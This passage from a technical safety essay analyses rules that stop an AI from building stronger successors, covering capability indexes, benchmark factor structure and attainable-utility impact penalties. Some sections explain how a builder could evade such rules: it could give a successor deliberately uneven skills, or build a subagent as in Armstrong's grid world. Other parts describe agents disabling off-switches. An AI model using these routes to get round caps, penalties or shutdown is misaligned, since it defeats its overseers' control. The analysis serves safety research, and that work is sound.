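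Margins can also apply to weaknesses, which offers a way to deal with D. A rule that ignores shortfalls of up to s points would forbid X if X beats A in at least one domain and doesn't trail A by more than s points in any domain.

- With s = 0, this is the every-domain rule and forbids only B.
- With s = 5, it also forbids D.
- With s = 40, it also forbids C.
- With s = 60, no shortfall is large enough to matter, and it becomes the any-domain rule.

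The two rules are therefore the ends of one scale. Moving along it narrows the every-domain rule's gap, but the boundary remains sharp. With s = 5, a successor that scores (95, 95, 95, 54) still passes.

### What the any-domain rule forbids

At its strictest, the rule forbids any program that does anything better than the builder. If arithmetic and chess are domains, the builder can't open a calculator that makes fewer mistakes than it does or start a chess engine that plays better than it does, because running a program counts as building. Software is usually useful because it does some job better than whoever runs it, such as sorting a million records, predicting tomorrow's weather, or holding a room at 20 degrees.

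The rule can forbid programs with no ability in the ordinary sense. Alexander proves that for any agent and any single deterministic environment, there is another agent that earns the same reward by replaying the first agent's moves and ignoring everything that happens. For example, a program that replays a recorded win against a fixed chess opponent would outscore a builder that loses to that opponent. The rule would forbid that program if the chess domain consisted of that one test.

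A defender can say that this misdescribes the builder. A profile describes a system together with its tools, so a builder that already has a calculator should get the calculator's score in arithmetic. The rule then permits the calculator and the builder's other tools. This is a good reply for existing software but not for new programs. People usually write a program because nothing they have does the job as well, and the rule forbids the builder to write those programs. The reply also raises the baseline, so a builder with a chess engine would be allowed to build a general system that plays chess at that level without one.

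The defender's better argument is that others can also write software. A builder that needs a new weather model can ask people to approve it, so a strict rule works as a trigger for review, though an inconvenient one. In return, if the rule allows no margin, no system in the line outscores the original builder in any tested domain, even if each system is checked only against its parent's scores. The every-domain rule never guarantees this. How much the guarantee is worth depends on how often the builder has to ask. If it writes dozens of scripts in an afternoon, reviewers will soon approve requests without reading them, or someone will exempt whole classes of software.

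### Capping a list of dangerous domains

The rule usually exempts domains that seem harmless. It then forbids X only if Sᵢ(X) > Sᵢ(A) for some domain i in a set L of dangerous domains. This allows calculators and chess engines, while scores in the listed domains still cannot rise from one generation to the next. Arbital discusses an AI with this kind of limit in a single domain, a "behaviorist" AI that has a reduced ability to model human minds and hence to manipulate people.

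Whether the rule permits each example system depends on which domains are listed. If only domain 1 is listed, the rule forbids B, C and D. If only domain 4 is listed, it forbids B but permits C and D. It would also then permit a system at (100, 100, 100, 60), because unlisted domains have no limit.

OpenAI has published lists of dangerous capabilities, though to decide on safeguards for its own models and not to govern what an AI may build. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

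- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome would not be possible without frontier AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Requiring that tests can measure a capability makes sense, because nobody can enforce a cap on something they can't measure. But a dangerous capability may then be missing from the list because the tests for it are poor. OpenAI keeps a separate list of capabilities for further research, which includes acting for long periods without human direction, replicating and resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. An earlier version of the framework had a single "Model Autonomy" category. The 2025 version split it into three and tracked only one of them, self-improvement.

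The 2025 version also dropped persuasion, on the grounds that its risks didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It does list harmful manipulation, but sets no levels for it and calls its approach exploratory. So one company may need two lists for different purposes.

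Such an omission could be serious for a successor rule. If the list includes breaking into computers but not persuasion, the rule would let the builder create a system that is no better at finding software flaws but can talk almost any employee into revealing a password. Several specialists, each within its caps, might also achieve together what none could alone. And if the list omits the design of AI systems, the rule would let the builder create a successor far better than itself at designing them, and only that successor's own obedience to the rule would limit what it built.

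A defender can answer that people can add domains as they learn of new dangers, and that a short list with known omissions is better than a complete one that nobody will follow. This is persuasive if dangerous successors arrive slowly enough for people to revise the list and the builder is not looking for what the list leaves out.

### How the boundaries between domains change the verdict

Both rules and every list of caps also depend on how tasks are grouped into domains. Suppose the builder scores 60 at finding flaws in software and 60 at explaining how to fix them. A successor scores 80 at finding flaws and 40 at explaining fixes, and matches the builder everywhere else. The any-domain rule forbids it. Now merge the two skills into one domain, "computer security", with equal numbers of tasks from each. Both systems score 60 in that domain and have identical profiles, so the rule permits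 the successor, because the merged score hides its 20-point gain in finding flaws, the more dangerous skill.

Splitting a domain can make the every-domain rule permit a successor it would otherwise forbid. B scores 70 in all four domains and dominates the builder. Suppose domain 4 is chemistry and is split equally into planning experiments and recalling facts. The builder scores 60 in both parts, while B scores 85 at planning and 55 at recall, which still averages 70. B no longer dominates the builder, so the rule permits it, although neither system has changed.

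Splitting a domain can bring new successors under the any-domain rule but never exempts one already covered, because a successor that is ahead over a whole domain is still ahead in some part of it. Under the every-domain rule, splitting can exempt successors that were covered but never brings in new ones. Whoever draws the domain boundaries can therefore make either rule stricter or more lenient without changing its wording, so a defender of either rule should insist that the builder has no say in the boundaries.

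If every task is its own domain, the every-domain rule permits any successor that gets even one question wrong that the builder gets right. The any-domain rule forbids nearly every successor, because almost any program will beat the builder at some task. If all tasks belong to one domain, both rules forbid a successor whenever its average score is higher than the builder's.

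## Reducing capability to a single index

A *capability index* is a single number computed from a capability profile. The simplest way to make one is to put every task into one domain. If I(X) is the index of system X and A is the builder, the rule forbids X whenever I(X) > I(A). Any two numbers can be compared, so an index lets us compare every pair of systems, including the pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

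An index should at least rank X above Y whenever X dominates Y. Every increasing index does this, where an index is *increasing* if raising any one domain score, with the others unchanged, always raises the index. To prove this, we replace the scores in Y's profile with X's, one domain at a time. Because X dominates Y, no replacement lowers a score and at least one raises a score, so the index never falls and rises at least once. The final profile is X's, so I(X) > I(Y).

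By the same argument, a successor that doesn't beat the builder in any domain can't have a higher index. A rule based on an increasing index therefore forbids every successor the every-domain rule forbids and permits every successor the any-domain rule permits.

The converse fails, because D, at (95, 95, 95, 55), averages 85 against the builder's 60 without dominating the builder. No other index would fix this, because a higher index would always mean dominance only if every incomparable pair tied, and that leads to a contradiction for the example systems, as shown earlier.

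An index solves the problem of chains of permitted steps. If each successor's index is no higher than its parent's, no system in the line has a higher index than the original builder. With a simple average, A can't build F (90, 90, 50, 50) on the way to G, because F's average of 70 is higher than A's. Tolerance margins still add up over successive steps.

### Averages and weakest domains

The most familiar index is a weighted average:

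I(X) = w₁S₁(X) + w₂S₂(X) + … + wₙSₙ(X)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, C averages 39.75, so the rule permits it, and D averages 85, so the rule forbids it. This improves on the every-domain rule for D but not for C, whose 40-point deficits in the other three domains outweigh its 39-point lead in domain 1. Economists would call this compensation. It makes sense for a student's final grade, but if domain 1 is breaking into computers, C's poor results in the other domains don't make it any worse at that.

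The more domains an index averages, the less a successor has to lose in each of the others to offset a large gain in one. With four equally weighted domains, a successor that scores 100 in one must average below about 47 in the rest to stay under the builder's index of 60. With forty domains, it can score 100 in one and 58.9 in the other 39, so a drop of about one point in each of those offsets a 40-point gain.

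Changing the weights helps only up to a point. The average forbids C if domain 1 carries more than 40/79 of the weight, just over half. But two domains can't both carry more than half, so no choice of weights forbids both C and its mirror image (20, 99, 20, 20). A practical alternative is to use several indexes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes separate ones for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, as described in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, though for a different purpose. A successor rule could use one index for each kind of danger, but it would then be close to a list of capped domains.

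Averages also depend on the units. Suppose someone rescales domain 1 so that each point above 60 counts as four. This doesn't affect dominance, but it raises C's score there to 216 and its average to 69, so the rule now forbids C.

Another option is to judge a system by its weakest domain. Zimmermann and colleagues define a system's *loss* in an environment as the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in the family achieves there. A "Gödel agent" is one whose largest loss is as small as possible. A simpler version measures each shortfall from 100 and gives a different result for D.

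| System | Equal-weight average | Largest shortfall from 100 | Largest shortfall from the best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (builder) | 60 | 40 | 39 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 29 |
| C | 39.75 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 85 | 45 | 15 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Measured from 100, D is weaker than the builder because of its 55 in domain 4, and the rule forbids only B. Measured from the best score among the five systems in each domain, D is the strongest, because no other system scores very high in domain 4 either. Adding a sixth system that scores (60, 60, 60, 100) raises D's largest loss to 45 and the builder's to 40, so D drops below the builder again although neither system's scores have changed.

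A weakest-domain measure also does not increase when a system improves only in its other domains. A successor at (100, 100, 100, 60) dominates the builder but has the same lowest score, so the rule would permit it. Judging each system by its best domain instead would rule out C and D, but a builder that scored 90 in one domain could then build a system that scores 90 in all of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

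Someone has to choose the weights and units of an average. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates them from data instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, between 0 and 1, is

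expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Take a model with θ = 150:

- On WeirdML, α(θ − d) = 0.08 × 4.6 ≈ 0.37, and the expected score is 59%.
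- On ARC-AGI, α(θ − d) = 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97, and the expected score is 72%.

To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain 2 ln(4)/α points of capability, which is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes it better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but worse at separating those far above or below it.

Epoch has only the scores, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They say that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity. The assumption worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted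 numbers accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

We can apply this to the five example systems by treating the four domains as benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope. The formula then predicts the same score for a system in every domain. Ho and colleagues choose the capability that minimizes the squared prediction errors. If we leave out a small penalty they add for stability, the best single prediction is the system's average score. The index therefore ranks the five systems in the same order as the equal-weight average, so it permits C and forbids D.

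This problem isn't limited to the example. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. Some won't get one at all, because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. In the four-domain example, C has three such scores and D has one, so neither would have a rating. Testing them on more benchmarks might give both a rating, but a chess engine that scores close to 1 at chess and 0 at everything else would never qualify. If the rule forbids only successors with a higher index, it allows unrated specialists, but extending it to every unrated system would also forbid most of the builder's scripts.

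The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so one model might score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. The general index uses almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to produce the cybersecurity version. A builder that had to keep its successor's general ECI below its own could therefore make the successor much better at hacking while barely changing its general score.

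A model's ECI can also change when its own scores do not. Epoch fits model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes jointly, so new results for other models can shift it. A successor that the rule permitted might therefore be rated stronger than its builder later, when it is already running. Freezing the difficulties and slopes when the builder is first tested would prevent this, but it would leave out any benchmark that appears afterward.

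Some critics object to such scales altogether. In *General capability*, the source of the earlier maths-test example, Lewis (2026) argues that existing measures are related to AI capability but clearly not identical to it, and that none has units of constant size. Epoch holds that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That may be too hopeful, since the size of a point depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, and another curve might fit the scores about as well. But a rule based only on which of two systems scores higher doesn't need equal units. The objection has more force against a tolerance margin, because nobody can say whether two points at 150 are the same allowance as two points at 130.

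*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that aggregating benchmarks is an attempt to extract more signal than they contain, and suggests tracking key milestones directly. In a successor rule, milestones such as "can break into a typical company network" would prevent strength in one capability from offsetting weakness in another, but the rule's writers would again have to decide which ones to list.

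### Weighting every possible environment

Another way to deal with the selection of tests is to leave none out. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate. In the form that Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

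The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward is bounded. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments make up most of the total weight. Every weight is positive, so the index is increasing in each V(π, μ).

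The weights suit a theory of general intelligence better than a safety rule. A realistic company network takes a long program to describe. If the shortest such program has 1,000 bits, the network's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. When total rewards lie between 0 and 1, going from complete failure to perfect success on that network raises a successor's index by at most this amount, and a tiny loss in some simple puzzle cancels the gain. A system that learns to handle the network through general learning ability will usually improve in many simple environments too, and Υ will reflect those improvements. But a system that specializes in the network may improve only there, which would barely change Υ.

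Nobody can compute Υ exactly, since no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so choosing a language for a successor rule also sets the weights. Environments with a list structure have short programs and high weights in a language designed around lists, like Lisp, while different environments do in one designed around logical rules, like Prolog. Legg and Veness note that no language is the canonical choice and that the choice matters for agents of limited ability.

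"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" describes a working test that generates random programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols, runs each program as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. The paper recommends running two agents on the same sample of programs when comparing them, because with separate samples one agent might do better just by getting easier environments. A comparison between a builder and its successor should also use the same sample for both.

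### Environments that vote

Alexander compares agents directly instead of giving them numerical scores, and treats environments as voters. Alexander first proves that no single environment is enough as the only voter.

The proof uses the replaying agent described earlier. A deterministic environment responds to the same actions in the same way, so an agent that repeats another's recorded actions, whatever it observes, earns the same total reward. If performance in one such environment were the only measure of intelligence, every agent would be as intelligent as some agent that ignores its observations.

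With more voters, we need to know which groups of environments can decide an election. An *ultrafilter* is a collection of winning groups that obeys four conditions:

- The empty group doesn't win.
- Adding voters to a winning group gives another winning group.
- If a group doesn't win, the group of all the other voters does.
- If two groups win, the voters they have in common also win.

The last condition is strange for an ordinary election, where two majorities may share only a single voter. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that the condition prevents cycles. Suppose one winning group ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above Z. The environments that belong to both groups rank X above Z, and if they form a winning group, the election also ranks X above Z.

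These conditions make every pair comparable. The environments fall into those where X earns more than Y, those where it earns less, and those where the two are equal. At most one of these groups can win, because any two have no environments in common, so if both won, the empty group would also have to win. If neither of the first two wins, both of their complements win, and so does the overlap of those complements, which is the third group.

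But when the list of domains is finite, Arrow's theorem applies and one domain decides every comparison. Suppose no domain could win on its own. Then, for each domain, the group of all the others would win, and so would the set of domains common to all those groups. That set is empty, which contradicts the first condition. On the four example domains, the comparator therefore gives the same results as a cap on a single domain. If that is domain 4, a successor at (100, 100, 100, 60) ties with the builder, so the comparator isn't even increasing.

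With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters in which no single environment determines the verdict. Mathematicians call these *free*, and have proved both that they exist and that it is impossible to exhibit one. A worse problem for anyone who wants to run tests is that the results of any finite number of them, even a million, would not affect the verdict. In a free ultrafilter no environment wins alone, so all the others win without it, and by applying the fourth condition repeatedly we can remove any finite number of environments and still have a winning group.

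Alexander designed the comparators for proving theorems about intelligence, and describes chess ratings as far more practical. A comparator counts who wins in an environment and ignores by how much, so a lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a positive number changes nothing important about it. Ignoring margins avoids the problem that changing the units can change an average, but a practical rule that did so would also lose the information that C leads the builder by 39 points instead of one.

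### Evidence for a general factor

Compensation matters less if systems like C are rare, as they are among today's AI models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that is good at coding tends to be good at mathematics too. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.73 still leaves nearly a quarter of randomly drawn pairs of models incomparable, with each model ahead on one of the two benchmarks.

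Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation in scores is shared across benchmarks. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation, and the main benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size.

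Related methods give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits a one-number scale to 40 sets of benchmark results and finds rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 with Artificial Analysis's main composite index. Two summaries of overlapping data should agree, so this mainly shows that the exact method of combining scores matters little for the models in the data.

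Epoch's second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates software and negative ones to vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognized it as "Claude", and the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's. Ho and colleagues had seen something similar in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

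Part of the general factor may reflect progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which produces correlations even between unrelated skills. Time accounts for some of the factor but not most of it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and still 77% after removing the trend in release dates.

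Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. One component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models are too few to support much of a conclusion. Krakauer also cites the fact that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, once the general factor was removed. Arithmetic alone would produce roughly this result. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it makes each model's five remainders add up to about zero, so the average correlation between them must be close to −¼. It is more informative that the two hard reasoning benchmarks stayed positively correlated with each other, as did basic arithmetic problems and coding.

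Model size may also help explain why scores on different tasks correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 19 kinds of task and found that one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. This factor seemed to be partly a proxy for a model's number of parameters. After controlling for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When the analysis included size and assumed an S-shaped relation between capability and score, it found two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 36%. But assuming the S-shaped relation without including size gave almost the same split, so the number of large factors seems to depend heavily on the assumed curve.

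*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The best overall description combined one general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn that the same total score can therefore mix general capability with skill at particular benchmarks in unknown proportions. As models grow, they can even improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

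### Whether the correlation would survive the rule

Epoch's post offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

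The post treats Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and similar tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they wouldn't need to do in a deep world. As evidence for the deep world, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI systems have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on, and that they program nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones. It still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. A mixture seems most likely, in which training in one area also improves performance in related areas, but less so the more the areas differ.

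The two explanations lead to different predictions about what a builder could do under the successor rule. As under the every-domain rule, the builder has an incentive, which the developers of existing models lacked, to make its successor weak in other domains. If the successor is weak enough there, it can be as strong as the builder likes in the domain that matters. In a contingent world this is easy and even saves money, because the builder can skip training for the other domains.

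In a deep world, it would be harder to raise only the chosen skill, since training that raised it would raise the others too. The builder could still weaken the other skills afterwards, for example by adding code that garbles the answers. The builder also doesn't have to build the kind of model that the studies cover. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, could only play Go, so its profile was more uneven than C's.

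The builder may not even need a very uneven profile. A successor can gain 40 points in one domain and keep the same forty-domain average by losing about one point in each of the others, and differences that small would hardly show in a table of correlations. Researchers could measure how easily a builder could do this with a general-purpose model by training models for a high score in one domain under a cap on their average. Studies of existing models can't answer this question, because no developer had a reason to keep the average down.

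## Measuring strength by what a system can bring about

A test score measures how well a system performs a task, but not what the system can bring about with that skill, so a rule based on scores depends on someone to list or weight the dangerous domains. We could instead compare the outcomes that each system could cause. A system that specializes in chess can cause little outside chess, whereas one that specializes in breaking into computers can get money, secrets and more computers to run on, and can use those to achieve many other outcomes.

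### Reachable outcomes

Let Reach(X) be the set of outcomes that system X could bring about from a given starting point. X is stronger than Y if Reach(X) contains everything in Reach(Y) and at least one other outcome.

This is another partial order, since each of two systems may be able to cause something the other can't. For the example systems, suppose that each domain consists of 100 tasks of increasing difficulty, that a system that scores 60 can do the easiest 60, and that the only outcomes are completed tasks. Reach(X) then contains Reach(Y) exactly when X scores at least as high as Y in every domain, so a rule based on this definition forbids B and permits C, D and E, as the every-domain rule does.

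The definition also ignores how likely an outcome is and how long it takes, and a system could cause almost anything with some tiny probability. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) replaces the yes or no with a number. It defines the reachability of a state as the expected value of γ^N under the best available policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the policy takes to reach the state, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state eight steps away has a reachability of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. A state the system can never reach has a reachability of 0.

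### Attainable utility

Getting to one particular state is only one kind of goal. Attainable utility extends the idea to any reward function R:

V_R(X) = the highest expected total of R that any policy open to X can achieve

Here are invented values for the builder and for two versions of C, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward for | Builder | C, if domain 1 is chess | C, if domain 1 is breaking into computers |
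|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a chess tournament | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.7 (by altering the results) |
| Gathering money | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Staying on when operators try to stop it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Writing a good novel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

A rule based on the average permits the chess specialist and forbids the intruder. No index of test scores could distinguish the two, because they have the same scores.

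The average depends on the weights, though. If the novel had more than about 68% of the weight, the builder would have a higher average than the intruder. We can avoid weights by comparing the systems reward by reward, but then both versions of C are incomparable with the builder.

Choosing rewards also means choosing weights. Krakovna and colleagues include explicit weights in their general formula, and their own measure weights every state equally. The effect of equal weighting depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. The host of the podcast AXRP raised this problem with Alex Turner, who developed much of the theory of attainable utility. In a world with an atmosphere, we care about temperature and pressure, but rewards for the positions of individual molecules would vastly outnumber rewards for either. Turner suggested using rewards of the same type as the reward for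 the agent's actual task. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide what that type is.

The choice of units also affects the average, as it does with test scores. Doubling a reward doubles its effect on the average without changing the best way to pursue it.

*Empowerment*, an older measure, does not use rewards. It is the most information, in the statistical sense, that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent later observes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that empowerment is too sensitive to how designers encode the actions.

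Turner describes power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to what average attainable utility measures. This makes the measure attractive for a safety rule, because power is useful for almost any goal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Turner also extends the theory to many other ways of making decisions, including quantilizing.

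### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues use attainable utility to measure how much an action changes what a single agent can do, rather than to compare two systems. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent its main reward R and subtracts a penalty for changing its ability to pursue a set of other rewards R₁, …, R_N, called auxiliary rewards. They designed it to prevent side effects, such as a factory robot wrecking a machine that its owners will need after they correct the robot's instructions. But AUP also penalizes an agent for gaining power, which might include power gained by building a strong successor.

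Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected total of Rᵢ if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues Rᵢ as well as it can. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

- penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|
- scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)
- AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and each has an attainable utility of 10 if the agent does nothing. Renting a data centre raises these to 14 and 13, so the penalty is 4 + 3 = 7 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the value in most of the paper's experiments, renting the data centre reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 7/20 ≈ 0.23. If wrecking a machine lowers the two values to 6 and 7, the agent loses the same amount of reward.

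The penalty covers gains as well as losses because of cases like shutdown. An agent about to be switched off has almost no attainable utility, so disabling the off-switch raises it enormously. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards that contained no information about side effects. The agent behaved as intended in all five worlds, but a version penalized only for losing the ability to earn those rewards disabled its off-switch. As few as five random rewards were enough to produce the intended behavior, which suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others. In later work on larger environments, one was enough. But as with the correlation between benchmark scores, the agents tested had little opportunity to become better at pursuing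 some goals without also becoming better at pursuing others.

### What the penalty compares

The result depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which the penalty compares the agent's own. There are three main choices:

- *Starting state*: how things stood when the agent began. This also penalizes changes that the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.
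- *Inaction*: how things would stand now if the agent had never acted. Suppose an agent gets a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.
- *Stepwise inaction*: how things would stand if the agent had acted as it did until now but did nothing at this step. The agent pays for each change only once and has no reason to undo it.

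The AUP formula uses the stepwise baseline, which in its simple form misses delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and operators will switch the agent off in two steps. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now and disabling the switch at the next step gives 249, so the penalty is only 1. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing the result of acting and then doing nothing for several steps with the result of doing nothing throughout. In the second case operators switch the agent off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

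The stepwise baseline includes the results of whatever the agent has already set in motion. In an example from the AXRP interview, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Because the baseline already includes the broken vase, the agent is penalized for closing the door. Once a successor is running, it becomes part of the baseline in the same way.

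### Power that the penalty doesn't record

Armstrong, who made the argument about satisficers becoming maximizers, worked out the consequences in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In its grid world, a robot called the builder can assemble a second robot from parts next to it. The builder gets its main reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The single auxiliary reward is worth 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The builder starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for that reward is γ⁸, or 0.43 if γ is 0.9.

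The first case uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only gains. Nothing in this world moves unless the builder acts, so the baseline stays at 0.43. The builder is penalized whenever it comes within eight moves of the red button, because it is then better able to press that button. This rules out the short corridor to the blue button, which passes close to the red one. The longer route takes 28 moves, which reduces the discounted main reward to only 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05.

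If the builder assembles the second robot, that robot can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine moves. On the way, it comes within one move of the red button, and at that point its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is 0.9. The builder is still eight moves from the red button, so the builder's attainable utility remains 0.43. The penalty is zero because it measures changes in what the builder can do, and the second robot holds the new power. The builder benefits from this plan as long as assembling the robot takes fewer than 19 turns.

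The trick works only if the builder gives up some control over the second robot. If the builder could shout "go south" and be obeyed, it could get the red button pressed in one move, and its own attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The builder must also keep its attainable utility steady during construction, so it programs the robot before attaching the legs and makes the program hard to change. The program makes the robot wait until it sees that the builder is not pursuing the auxiliary reward. Attainable utility is calculated as if the builder were pursuing that reward, in which case the robot would stay still and the builder's attainable utility would not rise.

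The stepwise baseline is weaker still. The builder programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the builder likes. Activating the second robot doesn't change the builder's attainable utility, and from then on the builder does nothing. Doing nothing never draws a penalty under this baseline, so the second robot can do anything.

Under the inaction baseline, some limits still apply. If the second robot were going to step on the red button, the builder could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise and the penalty would rise with it. A limit on what the builder *can* do has become a limit on what the second robot *does*. Penalties for losing ability also still apply. Suppose the second robot needs legs and the only pair belongs to the builder. If the builder gives them to a robot that won't take orders, the builder can no longer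 get the red button pressed when it wants and is penalized.

Armstrong also proved a general version of this difference between gains and losses. Fix the successor's program, and let V(A) be the most that the builder could achieve by changing only its own behaviour. Let V(A, X) be the most that the two could achieve if both worked towards the same reward. The second number can't be smaller, because the pair could always behave as before:

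V(A, X) ≥ V(A)

So a penalty that keeps V(A) from falling below some level does the same for V(A, X), but a penalty that keeps V(A) from rising doesn't limit how high V(A, X) can go.

| | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for gains in ability | fails | mostly fails |
| Penalty for losses in ability | fails | still works |

Only the top row matters for a rule against stronger successors. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reach the same conclusion about gains and consider the remaining restrictions too loose to constrain the agent.

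A grid world with one auxiliary reward is an easy case for the builder. With hundreds of rewards, the successor would have to keep the builder's ability to obtain each of them steady, all at the same time. Armstrong answers that a clever successor can satisfy many constraints, and that the plan only has to bring the total penalty below what the builder would otherwise incur. This is plausible for a very capable successor, but nobody has shown how hard it would be in a realistic setting.

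The builder doesn't need a second robot either. If it could lock its own steering so that it can't turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without being able to press it. The locked robot also counts as a successor under the definition used here. It scores as weak on attainable utility because it has closed off some of its options, even though it now reaches the blue button much sooner.

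### The boulder

An obvious fix is to add the second robot's attainable utility to the penalty. When that robot stands beside the red button, it could go south and press the button, and the penalty should include that ability.

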